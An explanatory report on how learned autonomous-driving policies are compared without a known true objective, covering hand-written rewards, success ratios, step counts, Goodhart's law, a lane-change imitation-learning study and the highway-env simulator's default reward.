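# Comparing learned driving policies when the true objective is unknown: hand-written rewards, success ratios and step counts

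## Why driving has no given objective, and what is measured instead

A driving policy is a rule that maps what a vehicle observes, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, to what it does next. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but increasingly they have a machine learn it from recordings of human driving or by trial and error in a simulator. Training produces many candidate policies, and someone then has to decide which drives best.

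Comparing driving policies would be easy if we had the true objective, a full ranking of ways of driving that the people affected would endorse, but nobody has written one down. Researchers instead compare policies by indicators, numbers that stand in for the true objective. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) wrote that because the true reward for driving is unknown, they used their own formula as "a consistent indicator" across methods. The conclusions such an indicator can support are less obvious than they seem, so it helps to start with how a number ranks policies.

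### Policies, returns and rankings

Testers usually run a policy in episodes. An episode is one test drive, which ends when the vehicle succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The record of what the vehicle encountered and did during the episode is called a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each step of the trajectory, such as a small positive number for progress or a large negative number for a collision. The sum of these numbers over the episode is called the return.

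Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, give the general form. Let G be any score for a whole trajectory; the return is one such score. A policy meets different traffic on every drive, so its own score is an average over the drives it would produce:

J(policy) = E[G(trajectory)]

Here E is the expected value, and when G is the return, J is the expected return. Nobody can observe J directly, so testers estimate it by running the policy for many episodes and taking the mean of G.

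Any choice of J ranks every possible policy, but many functions could serve as J, and they produce different rankings. In a toy case from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), a safe drive earns a return of 10, a car that stays parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which places it above the parked car. If a crash earns −100 instead, the same policy has an expected return of −1 and ranks below the parked car. The two rank equally when a crash earns −90. Which ranking is right depends on how bad a crash is compared with a trip not made, and the formula cannot settle that because a person chose the return for a crash.

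### Why nobody can look the objective up

The rules of chess provide an objective. A win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, and a better player scores more on average. Many video games also display a score. Driving has traffic law and a destination, but these are not nearly enough to define an objective J.

Driving has no given objective partly because so many things matter. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and a range of effects on people outside the car, from cyclists to whoever maintains the road. A designer has to measure each of these and weigh it against the others, deciding, for example, how many minutes of delay are as bad as one hard braking, or how many hard brakings are as bad as a small rise in the risk of hitting a cyclist. The answers also depend on who gives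 them, since passengers, manufacturers, regulators, residents and pedestrians have different interests. Knox and colleagues point out that the proper weights may also differ between regions for the same car.

Governments have described the driving they want in words. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global regulation for fully automated driving requires performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles without weights, including that a self-driving vehicle should respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably, drive smoothly and take particular care around vulnerable road users. When the government had asked the public what "careful and competent" driving is, respondents described behaviours, and "no clear definition" emerged.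 The government also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out, partly because small early fleets will not yield enough data to show whether a vehicle meets one. In an earlier consultation, 56% favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

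People agree about flagrant cases. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) describes a poll in which about twenty participants chose between pairs of paths drawn from above. All of them rejected the path that hit a car and the one that ran onto a walkway. Nearly 30% preferred driving straight and stopping a little short of a target to changing lanes to reach it. Seven of twenty respondents chose a path that involved a collision with a cyclist, perhaps because such a collision is hard to notice in an overhead drawing. The poll is tiny, but it is plausible that people agree about extreme cases and disagree over trade-offs. Competing policies that have already learned to stay off walkways differ mostly in how they handle those trade-offs.

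Choosing the best of several candidate objectives requires a way to judge them. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a driving utility function (their term for G) conforms to the interests of the people concerned. They report, from anecdote, that designers train a policy on a candidate formula, watch it drive and adjust the formula.

Two later proposals narrow this gap. Muslimani and colleagues, among them Knox, ask a person to compare pairs of trajectories, or of distributions over trajectories, and then check how often the returns under a given reward put the pairs in the same order. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

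(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P counts the pairs on which person and reward agree, Q the pairs on which they disagree, X the pairs that tie only under the reward and Y the pairs that tie only for the person. A value of 1 means identical orderings and −1 means reversed ones. In a study with eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, on a small test task unrelated to driving, access to the coefficient raised the rate at which they picked rewards that trained good policies by 41%. The method needs no true objective, which is its great attraction. It does need somebody's preferences, and so the question of whose preferences count comes back in.

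*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on an established driving score, EPDMS, which extends the composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark. Annotators marked short clips of human driving as reasonable or unreasonable in context, and the researchers checked whether EPDMS was higher for the reasonable clips. It separated the two groups only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 57.67%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable clip outscores a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so chance would give 50%. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers had gathered stretches in which human drivers scored badly under such rules, for example because they left their lane to get round an obstacle. EPDMS may do much better on ordinary traffic, but the result still matters for comparing strong policies, because they are most likely to differ in unusual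 situations.

### The substitutes

The most direct substitute for the true objective is a hand-written reward. Researchers write a formula, run each policy and compare mean returns. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page in the documentation of the highway-env simulator, gives a typical example, in which the reward grows with speed and collisions are penalized. The page states that it does not address how to choose a reward for realistic driving.

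A success ratio is the share of episodes that meet a stated definition of success, so it depends heavily on that definition. A lane-change experiment can count completed lane changes, while *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts only drives that reach the target without a safety-critical infraction. A step count can be the number of decisions a policy takes to finish a manoeuvre, where a very high number means hesitation, or the number of consecutive decisions it makes without a collision, where higher is better. Composite scores combine several measurements into one number. The driving score of the CARLA simulator, for instance, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction.

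Other indicators use people as the standard. Distance from an expert is the gap, often in metres, between the path a policy plans and the path a human or a trusted program took in the same situation. Human ratings come from people who score drives or choose between them. Road counts, such as crashes or injuries per million miles, come closest to what the public cares about, but they exist only for vehicles that already drive in traffic.

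Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, instead of relying on one written by hand. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, provided that this reward is a weighted sum of known features. But it may never recover the reward itself, so it does not give the tester a measure for comparing policies.

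The same policy can also look good or bad depending on how the test runs. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine which situations it faces next. In an open-loop test, a program scores the policy's output on each recorded situation, then moves to the next recording regardless of that output. A policy that steers ten centimetres too far to the right at every decision makes a ten-centimetre error on each recorded frame, because every frame starts from the human driver's position, and its average looks excellent. In a closed loop the errors add up, and after twenty decisions without a correction the car is two metres off its line.

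Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Distance from a recorded path penalises sensible alternatives, such as passing a parked van a second later than the human did, and recorded traffic does not react to the car being tested. Closed-loop results also have weaknesses, since they depend on the simulator's physics, the low-level controller that turns plans into steering, and chance events in each scenario. The two kinds of test also rank methods differently. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), methods that drive slowly to stay safe rank high on recorded data but lower in closed-loop simulation, where they run into time limits and penalties for slow driving.

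### Consistent and authoritative

An indicator is consistent if it scores every policy by the same rule. It is authoritative if people would endorse its ranking. The two are easy to confuse because a consistent score looks impartial, which seems like a reason to accept its ranking.

In an invented example, three policies each drive the same short route a hundred times. A drive earns 20 points for arriving and loses one point per minute and 50 points for a collision.

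| Policy | Arrivals | Collisions | Average minutes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 98 | 2 | 4 | 14.6 |
| Steady | 100 | 0 | 6 | 14.0 |
| Timid | 100 | 0 | 9 | 11.0 |

Pushy scores highest, despite colliding on every fiftieth trip. Almost anyone who had to share a road with these three would rank it last. Yet the indicator is consistent, because it scores all three with the same formula on the same route. More test drives would not help, since they would only measure the 14.6 more precisely. The fault lies in the collision penalty. If it is above 80 points, Pushy falls behind Steady, and if it is above 230, Pushy falls behind Timid as well. Formulas with these higher penalties are just as consistent as the original.

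A comparison is still meaningless without consistent scoring, which anyone can check by reading the scoring code. Establishing the scoring's authority requires evidence about what people accept. One comparison in the table doesn't depend on the exact weights. Steady arrives as often as Timid, collides as rarely and takes less time, so every formula that rewards arrival and penalises collisions and delay ranks Steady higher. When one policy is at least as good on every measured attribute and better on some, a hand-written reward with the right signs gives the right order for those attributes. An unmeasured attribute could still reverse that order, for example if Steady brakes so hard that passengers feel sick. The weights determine the order when each policy is better on a different attribute, as with Pushy and Steady.

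### Reading an indicator and optimising it

Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A number that helps evaluate a driving policy may therefore stop being informative once a policy is trained on it. Suppose that ordinary drivers who change lanes less often also crash less often. Counting the lane changes of a policy trained on something else then gives a researcher a little information about its safety. But a policy that loses points for each lane change during training can score well by staying in its lane whatever happens. Knox and colleagues, in the 2021 version of their article, object to a published reward with such a penalty because it discourages moving away from a pedestrian or a vehicle behaving unpredictably.

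*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model to explain why the link between a measure and the true goal breaks. The model treats the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy. M and G may correlate well across all policies, but optimisation selects the policies with the highest M, which can come from a high G or a large discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the correlation among top scorers falls towards zero, though extremely slowly. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of G, this correlation turns negative and pushing M higher makes the outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation remains useful as long as extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy. Nobody can say which case applies to driving, because measuring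 the discrepancy would require knowing the true objective.

A high score is stronger evidence that a policy drives well if the policy was not trained on that score. The difference can be hard to see in a table of results, because researchers can also optimise a score by choosing which designs to publish. A team that tries thirty designs and publishes the one with the best benchmark result has optimised for the benchmark, even if no policy received it as a reward.

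## A lane-change study scored by a hand-written reward, a success ratio and step counts

Wang and colleagues scored five learned lane-change policies with a hand-written reward. Two of the policies were trained on that same reward, and they scored lowest on it. The other three learned by imitating an expert, and one of these, the study's own method, scored close to the expert. The study also reports a success ratio and two step counts, so readers can check where the reward agrees with other indicators.

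### The road, the actions and the expert

The simulated road is a 500-metre stretch of highway with three lanes in each direction. The other vehicles start at 65 to 80 km/h, have target speeds of 95 to 110 km/h and keep about one to three seconds apart. The test vehicle enters in the middle lane and, after about 50 metres, receives a command to move left or right. From then on its policy makes ten decisions a second. Vehicles in the target lane make room only if the test vehicle comes close enough, judged by its sideways position and speed. If they don't make room, it may have to abort the lane change.

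At each step the policy chooses one of five actions. It can stay in its own lane and aim for the gap ahead, alongside or behind in the target lane, keep following the car in front, or move sideways into the gap alongside. Separate controllers turn the choice into steering and acceleration. Only one of the five actions starts a lane change, so a large part of the policy's task is learning when to take it.

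The expert is a program with full access to the models that drive the other vehicles. At each step it computes where those vehicles will be next, and it moves sideways only if doing so is safe and keeps the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, below a comfort threshold. It picks the gap it can enter soonest. The learned policies receive 44 numbers, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but have no access to the models. Since they lack the expert's predictions, it may be reasonable for them to wait longer than the expert does.

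### Five ways to learn a lane change

The two reinforcement learning baselines maximise the hand-written reward. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) limits how far each training update can change the policy. BC+TRPO combines TRPO with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation.

The three imitation methods learned from 5,000 of the expert's lane changes. In GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for fooling it. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) gives the discriminator a special form:

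D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and f is a learned score. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). AIRL therefore produces both a policy and a reward function built around f, whereas GAIL produces only a policy.

Wang and colleagues add four "semantic" rewards to AIRL and call the result AugAIRL. A successful lane change earns +15, a crash −30, an intrusion into another vehicle's safety margin −1 and a sideways move +0.3. Adding these terms directly to AIRL's reward improved the policy only marginally. They instead fed the terms into the last layer of the discriminator and let training set a weight for each.

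In an ordinary hand-written reward, −30 for a crash and +15 for a success would make one crash as bad as two successes are good, but AugAIRL multiplies each constant by its own trainable weight. That weight depends on how well the event helps the discriminator tell the policy from the expert. The researchers chose the constants partly so that the terms would add up to similar amounts over an episode. For example, a lane change with 58 steps of sideways movement collects about 17 points at 0.3 a step, close to the 15 for success.

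### Four metrics and a table

Earlier imitation studies had often reported only accumulated reward and episode length, which Wang and colleagues considered too little for lane changes. They use four metrics:

- The success ratio is the number of successful lane changes divided by the number of attempts.
- Decision steps run from the lane-change command to the end of the lane-change process.
- Lane-changing steps run from the first sideways movement to the completion of the change.
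- Total reward is the sum of the hand-written reward over the manoeuvre.

The hand-written reward covers safety, efficiency and comfort, and follows the rules that the expert obeys. It doesn't include the semantic rewards. The researchers write that they "just use the designed reward as an indicator" and not for training, but this can be true only of the imitation methods, because TRPO and BC+TRPO were trained on that reward.

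The table gives the means for the last saved model of each method, with the standard deviation of the total reward in brackets.

| Method | Total reward | Success ratio | Decision steps | Lane-changing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 14.89 (7.93) | 0.46 | 129.78 | 54.86 |
| BC+TRPO | 15.11 (6.54) | 0.41 | 122.38 | 56.29 |
| GAIL | 15.67 (5.78) | 0.955 | 77.44 | 55.57 |
| AIRL | 17.58 (4.58) | 0.99 | 67.54 | 52.53 |
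| AugAIRL | 22.12 (2.81) | 1.00 | 65.58 | 58.28 |
| Expert | 24.21 | 1.00 | 67.74 | 58.18 |

Wang and colleagues judge each mean by how close it is to the expert's. They describe AugAIRL as superior "in all the four metrics", but AIRL is closer on decision steps, differing from the expert by 0.2 steps compared with 2.2 for AugAIRL. Elsewhere they write "almost all the metrics", which fits the table.

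The difference is a fifth of a second, and AugAIRL reproduces the expert's timing better even though it does worse on decision steps. Subtracting lane-changing steps from decision steps gives the approximate wait before the vehicle starts to move sideways. The expert waits 9.6 steps, AugAIRL 7.3 and AIRL 15.0. AIRL waits about half a second longer than the expert and then crosses about half a second faster, so its two errors cancel in the decision-step total.

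### Similar rewards, very different success

Judged by total reward alone, BC+TRPO and GAIL would look equal, since they differ by only 0.56, less than a tenth of either one's standard deviation. But GAIL completes 95.5% of its lane changes, while BC+TRPO completes 41%.

The rewards can be this close only if the formula penalizes failed lane changes lightly or rewards something that failed drives have more of, such as time. If a formula gives a small reward for every step of calm driving, a policy that delays for 120 steps can score as much as one that finishes the lane change in 77.

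The results in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) show the same thing. Delavari and colleagues trained policies in the CARLA simulator with different sets of permitted steering actions. On routes with one turn, the policy with the highest mean reward, 53,974, reached its goal in 25% of episodes. Another policy scored 45,105 and reached the goal in 75%. Their episodes lasted 554 and 464 steps on average, which works out to almost the same reward per step, 97.4 and 97.2, so almost all of the difference in reward came from driving for longer. The formula gives points for staying centred in the lane, pointing along the road, keeping a moderate speed and getting nearer the goal. Reaching the goal adds 200 points, about as much as two ordinary steps.

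Learned rewards can have a similar problem. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, a 2025 paper that trains simulated drivers with AIRL, explains that a stronger discriminator lowers the reward for continuing, so the policy has less incentive to avoid collisions and leaving the track, which end the episode. The researchers add an adjustable offset to the reward to encourage the policy to survive longer. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking of policies when their episodes differ in length.

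The lane-change table has a second mismatch, in the opposite direction. From AIRL to AugAIRL, the success ratio rises by only 0.01, but total reward rises by 4.54, more than it does from TRPO to AIRL. AIRL already succeeds almost every time, so the reward reflects a difference that the success ratio can't. AugAIRL may keep better distances or drive more smoothly. A passenger would care which it is, but the total reward doesn't show this.

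The simplest explanation for the low scores of TRPO and BC+TRPO is that their training failed. The expert's 24.21 shows that much higher returns were possible, and neither baseline found them. The scores are therefore weak evidence against Goodhart's law, even though training on a measure ought to raise it, if anything too much. A stronger optimiser might have learned to drive like the expert or exploited a flaw in the reward formula to score even higher, but the experiment doesn't show which.

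### The expert's influence on the scores

The hand-written reward follows the expert's own rules, so the expert and any policy that copied it faithfully were bound to score well. A policy that let two cars pass and then merged into a large gap behind them would satisfy many passengers, but it could score lower because the reward, like the expert, favors the fastest gap. The difference in reward between the imitation methods and the baselines therefore partly measures how closely the policies resemble this expert.

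However, TRPO and BC+TRPO also had an advantage, because they could optimise the scoring formula directly. The success ratio supports the ranking too, and it doesn't depend on the formula. Policies that complete fewer than half of their lane changes are worse at this task than policies that complete nearly all of them, even if one disagrees with the expert's choice of gaps. The reward's bias matters more when comparing GAIL, AIRL and AugAIRL, which all succeed at least 95% of the time.

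Judging policies by closeness to the expert also means that none can count as better than the expert. A policy that earned a total reward of 30 would count as worse than AugAIRL because it is further from the expert's 24.21. For step counts, closeness avoids the assumption that faster is better, but it treats the expert's 67.74 steps as ideal for policies that cannot predict the traffic as the expert can.

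AugAIRL's training also overlaps with its test. It receives a signal for each successful lane change, which is what the success ratio counts. It receives another for moving sideways, which encourages an early start, and decision steps measure how soon it finishes. It waits 7.3 steps against the expert's 9.6, as one would expect if this bonus made it start slightly earlier than the expert. GAIL and AIRL received neither signal.

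It is fine to train a vehicle to complete lane changes when that is what people want, but the overlap limits what can be concluded from the comparison. It shows that AIRL with knowledge of the task does better than AIRL without it, which is a weaker result than showing that one learning algorithm is better than another. Giving GAIL the same four signals would help separate the effect of task knowledge from that of the algorithm. The failed attempt to add the semantic rewards directly to AIRL's reward is some evidence that how they are added also matters.

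The hand-written reward can be defended because it scores all five policies and the expert by the same standard. AIRL and AugAIRL each learn a reward, but on different scales, so their totals cannot be compared. The study also reports three other metrics, which reveal the hand-written reward's worst failure, giving BC+TRPO and GAIL nearly equal scores.

In *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, Wang, Li and Chan (2021), three of the original researchers, later reused the success ratio, decision steps and total reward for a method that adapts to new driving styles. They replaced the fixed reward formula with a reward computed from the discriminator, log D − log(1 − D), and wrote that a larger total is better. But they also explain that at the end of ideal training the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both the expert and the policy. The reward is then log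 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0 at every step, so a perfect imitator would total zero. And if each method is scored by its own discriminator, their totals are not on a common scale. The hand-written reward, though biased, was a better basis for comparing methods because it scored them all with the same formula.

### A high step count can mean slowness or failure

TRPO averages 129.78 decision steps, or 13 seconds, against the expert's 6.8. It also fails in 54% of its attempts, and Wang and colleagues do not say how failed attempts affect the average, so the longer time does not necessarily mean that TRPO hesitates.

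If the average includes failures and TRPO's successful lane changes take exactly as long as the expert's, the failed attempts must average (129.78 − 0.46 × 67.74) / 0.54 ≈ 183 steps. At ten steps a second, this is about 18 seconds, which is how long a car at 89 km/h takes to cover the remaining 450 metres of road. The 129.78-step average is therefore consistent with TRPO either changing lanes as quickly as the expert or driving to the end of the road without changing lanes.

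If the failures are instead crashes after 80 steps on average, the successful changes must average about 188 steps, nearly three times the expert's figure. If the average excludes failures, successful changes take 130 steps on average. These three cases describe quite different policies, which an engineer would try to fix in different ways.

Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, decision steps are high and lane-changing steps low because the vehicle doesn't move sideways. This suggests that the averages include failed attempts, with few or no lane-changing steps. But if all of TRPO's failures counted as zero, its successful changes would average 54.86 / 0.46 ≈ 119 lane-changing steps, twice the expert's number. It is more likely that many of its failures involve some sideways movement, such as an aborted change or a crash partway across, or that the researchers left some failures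 out. This hardly affects the averages for AIRL and AugAIRL, because they rarely fail.

The 2021 study by Wang, Li and Chan replaces lane-changing steps with roll-out steps, explicitly defined as the length of an episode until a crash, a successful lane change or the end of a prolonged drive. The average still mixes quick successes with quick crashes. Delavari and colleagues recommend reading episode length together with success, because long episodes suggest careful driving when many succeed and wandering when few do. Separate averages for successes, crashes and timeouts would be clearer still and would require two more columns.

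Even when no lane change fails, neither a higher nor a lower step count is inherently better. Wang, Li and Chan trained policies on conservative, neutral and aggressive simulated experts, and the policy that learned the aggressive style finished its lane changes soonest. They took this as a sign that it had learned the right style. The same low count would have been an error for a policy trained on the conservative expert.

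### What fifty episodes can establish

The table shows training results. Wang and colleagues separately tested five saved versions, or checkpoints, of each policy, running each checkpoint for 50 episodes. AugAIRL's success ratio approached 1.0 sooner than the others'.

A policy that succeeds in all 50 episodes could still fail in about one lane change out of fourteen, which would be intolerable on a real highway. If a policy succeeds with probability p, and episodes are independent, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p⁵⁰. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower bound is the p for which p⁵⁰ = 0.025, or about 0.93.

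By the same arithmetic, 50 episodes are enough to distinguish TRPO from GAIL in the table, but far too few to distinguish AIRL from AugAIRL. A policy that succeeded in 23 of 50 episodes has an interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.61, and one that succeeded in 48 has an interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.995, so the two don't overlap. Smaller differences need far more episodes. A policy with a true success ratio of 0.99, like AIRL's in the table, would get a perfect score in 61% of 50-episode tests, and one with GAIL's 0.955 would do so in 10%. To put the lower bound at 0.99, a tester would need about 370 consecutive successes.

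The five checkpoints are different policies from different stages of training, so pooling their 250 episodes would not measure the success rate of any one policy. The 300 test episodes in the study by Wang, Li and Chan are a real improvement, because success in all of them would put the lower bound on the success rate at about 0.988.

The calculation also holds only if episodes differ from one another. Delavari and colleagues ran each policy five times on each of four one-turn routes, and the policy always took its most probable action. Three of the five policies they tested had success ratios of 25%, 50% and 75% on these routes under the plain and masked action sets, as would happen if a policy either always or never completed a given route. In that case the repeats add almost no information, and the effective sample size is closer to four than to twenty.

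Wang and colleagues also count a small variance in a metric as a merit, but a high success ratio has a small variance almost automatically. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of the success ratio over batches of n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. In each training iteration a policy drives for 1,024 steps, or about eight attempts at TRPO's pace. With p = 0.46, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the reported figure is 0.17. TRPO's apparent instability on this metric may therefore be only the noise of small batches.

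### Reporting the parts separately

The near-tie between BC+TRPO and GAIL would be easier to understand if the parts of the total reward were reported separately, as they are in several later studies. *Meta Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Change Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a safety reward and an efficiency reward alongside success and collision rates. Early in training, its policy had success and collision rates near zero because it hardly ever tried to change lanes. A success ratio alone would not distinguish this policy from one that crashed every time. After a few training updates on a new task, the policy succeeded more often and collided less than a conventionally pretrained one, but the separate rewards show that it scored slightly lower on efficiency.

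Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, split the return into efficiency, comfort, risk and collision. They compared their planner, which accepts a new policy only when it is confident of an improvement, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a planner built from fixed rules. In one scenario, where a truck 15 metres ahead suddenly cuts in, their planner's return was 44.7% higher than PPO's. Its efficiency reward was only 3.5% higher, but its comfort reward was 60.3% higher, its risk penalty was 28.2% lower and, unlike PPO, it had no collision penalty.

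The rule-based planner did better than the new one on comfort and risk, but its success rate was 73 percentage points lower over 100 test episodes in which the truck cut in. When a car ten metres ahead braked hard, it failed every time. Hu and colleagues explain that it drives conservatively and cannot manage the emergency, whereas their planner swerves. Someone who read only the comfort and risk components would choose the planner that crashes, so the components, like the total, need to be read alongside the success rate.

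Splitting the return does not remove the designer's weights either. In this formula a collision subtracts 20 points and each step at the speed limit adds 1.5, so just over thirteen such steps offset a collision. Percentage differences in return are also less informative than they look, because the return's zero point is arbitrary. If one policy scores 10 and another 14.47, the second is 44.7% better. Adding 100 points to every episode would reduce that advantage to 4.1% without changing either policy or their ranking. Success rates avoid this problem because zero always means that no episode succeeded.

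Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, keep collisions apart from the reward altogether. One vehicle must cross an intersection without traffic lights while four others pass through at constant speed. The reward at each step is

r = −6 ((v − 5)/5)² − 100 Σ 1/(d² + 0.01)

where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second, d is its distance in metres from another vehicle, and the sum runs over the four others. The formula thus penalises departures from 5 metres per second and closeness to other traffic.

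Xie and Liu use a planner instead of a rule-based expert. Given a complete model of the traffic, the planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest reward. Each search takes about six minutes, and the planner avoided collisions from every starting position. A policy's gap is the planner's mean reward minus its own, with later rewards counting slightly less. Since the planner maximises the same formula that scores the policies, a smaller gap means a higher reward. One policy beat the planner by 0.15 points in the easiest traffic layout, so the planner isn't perfectly optimal.

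They trained each of four methods from five random starting points and tested the resulting policies on 20,000 drives per method.

| Method | Reward gap to planner | Collisions in 20,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout Classification Policy Iteration (RCPI) | 0.55 | 1 |
| Discrete-action Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (D-DDPG) | 9.92 | 26 |
| Deep Q-Network (DQN) | 18.40 | 79 |
| Fitted Value Iteration (FVI) | 20.98 | 20 |

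RCPI is best on both measures, but the other three rank differently on each. Xie and Liu point out that D-DDPG has a smaller gap than FVI but slightly more collisions. The difference in collisions could easily be luck, because if both policies were equally dangerous, 46 collisions would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 20 nearly half the time. Comparing DQN with FVI gives stronger evidence that the rankings differ, because DQN earns more reward but crashes four times as often.

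This can happen because the reward is averaged over all drives. A collision occurs when two vehicles come within half a metre, where the formula subtracts about 385 points per step. Over 20,000 drives, 26 such steps lower D-DDPG's mean by about half a point, out of a gap of almost ten. Closer contact is penalised more, but small differences in speed and spacing on thousands of uneventful drives can still outweigh a handful of crashes. With 50 episodes per policy, as in the lane-change study, the collisions would probably not have appeared. Even DQN, with 79 collisions in 20,000 drives, would complete 50 drives without a crash about four times in five.

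## The highway-env simulator: counting safe steps and collision-free episodes

When a reward adds up speed, spacing and crashes, small gains on uneventful drives can outweigh a few collisions, as happened in Xie and Liu's intersection tests. Counting only collisions avoids this. Many researchers do so in highway-env, an open-source simulator of multilane traffic, and report the share of episodes without a crash or the number of decisions a policy makes before its first crash. Highway-env also has a default hand-written reward, so the same driver can be scored both ways, and the results differ most for slow drivers.

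### The default reward

In the default settings, the test vehicle shares a straight four-lane highway with 50 others. Its policy picks one of five actions every second for 40 seconds: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up, slow down or carry on. A crash ends the episode early. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* describes the aim as reaching a high speed while avoiding collisions, with some reward for keeping right.

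The formula for each step is

r = 0.4 × (v − 20)/10 + 0.1 × lane − crash

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second. The program keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, so a car gains nothing for speed below 20 m/s and nothing extra above 30. The lane term runs from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and the crash term is 1 on a step with a collision and 0 otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 0.5, and the program rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

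R = (r + 1)/1.5

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulator, deliberately keeps this reward formula simple instead of trying to specify realistic driving, and hopes that sensible driving will emerge from training. The formula doesn't reward a safe following distance, for example, but a policy should learn to keep one because the car in front may brake at any time.

### A crawler and a racer

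The following figures were calculated for this report by applying the formula and stopping rule in the Farama Foundation's source code to two invented drivers who stay in the rightmost lane.

The crawler holds 20 m/s and never crashes. It earns (0.1 + 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.73 per step, or 29.3 over the 40 steps. The racer holds 30 m/s and earns 1 per step, or 40 if it survives. If it crashes on the 20th step, it gets 19 from the earlier steps and at most 0.33 for the crash step, for a total of at most about 19.3.

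If the racer crashes in a share p of its episodes, always on the 20th decision, its mean return is 40(1 − p) + 19.3p. This equals the crawler's 29.3 when p is about 0.52, so the racer can crash in about half its episodes and still match the mean return of the crawler, which never crashes. The crawler's success ratio is then 100% and the racer's is 48%. The crawler makes 40 decisions without a collision, and the racer averages about 29.

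The rescaling step matters more than it seems to. Without it, the three outcomes rank differently:

| Driver in the rightmost lane | Return before rescaling | Return after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, no crash | 4.0 | 29.3 |
| 30 m/s, no crash | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 30 m/s, crash on the 20th decision | 9.0 | 19.3 |

Before rescaling, even a racer that crashes every time scores more than twice as much as the crawler, but after rescaling it scores ten points less. The shift effectively adds a survival bonus of 0.67 points for every step a car is still driving. Because a crash cuts the episode short, rescaling can change which policy is best, contrary to the Farama Foundation's documentation, which states that shifting and scaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

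The documentation explains that highway-env forbids negative rewards because a policy that loses points on every step may learn to crash early to stop the losses. This could not happen with the default weights, since only the crash itself scores below zero. It could happen if a user added a penalty, such as one for lane changes, so the rule is a sensible precaution for a simulator that people are meant to modify.

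The loss of future rewards provides nearly all of the deterrent against crashing. A racer that crashes on the 20th decision loses 20.7 points, made up of 20 points it would have earned on the remaining steps and a collision penalty of 0.67. A racer that crashes on the last decision loses only the 0.67, which it can make up by driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 for two and a half seconds. A late crash therefore lowers the score less, even though it would be just as serious for the passengers.

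A car that stands still in the rightmost lane also earns 0.73 per step, because the formula treats all speeds up to 20 m/s the same. The experimenter decides whether a policy can go that slowly. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), for instance, lists target speeds from 0 to 30 m/s in steps of 5 m/s.

### Success steps

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced success steps as a measure for a new kind of driver, the large language model. Its driver, GPT-3.5, received a written description of the traffic and returned one of the five actions. Before each decision, the system looked up similar situations in a memory of past drives and added them to the prompt as worked examples. After a crash, the system used GPT-4 to look for the bad decision and stored a corrected version.

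Success steps are the number of consecutive decisions, made once a second, without a collision, up to a limit of 30. An episode that reaches the limit counts as a success. According to the paper's appendix, the car should get through traffic "at a reasonable speed", but neither measure includes speed. The default instruction to the model was only to drive safely and avoid collisions.

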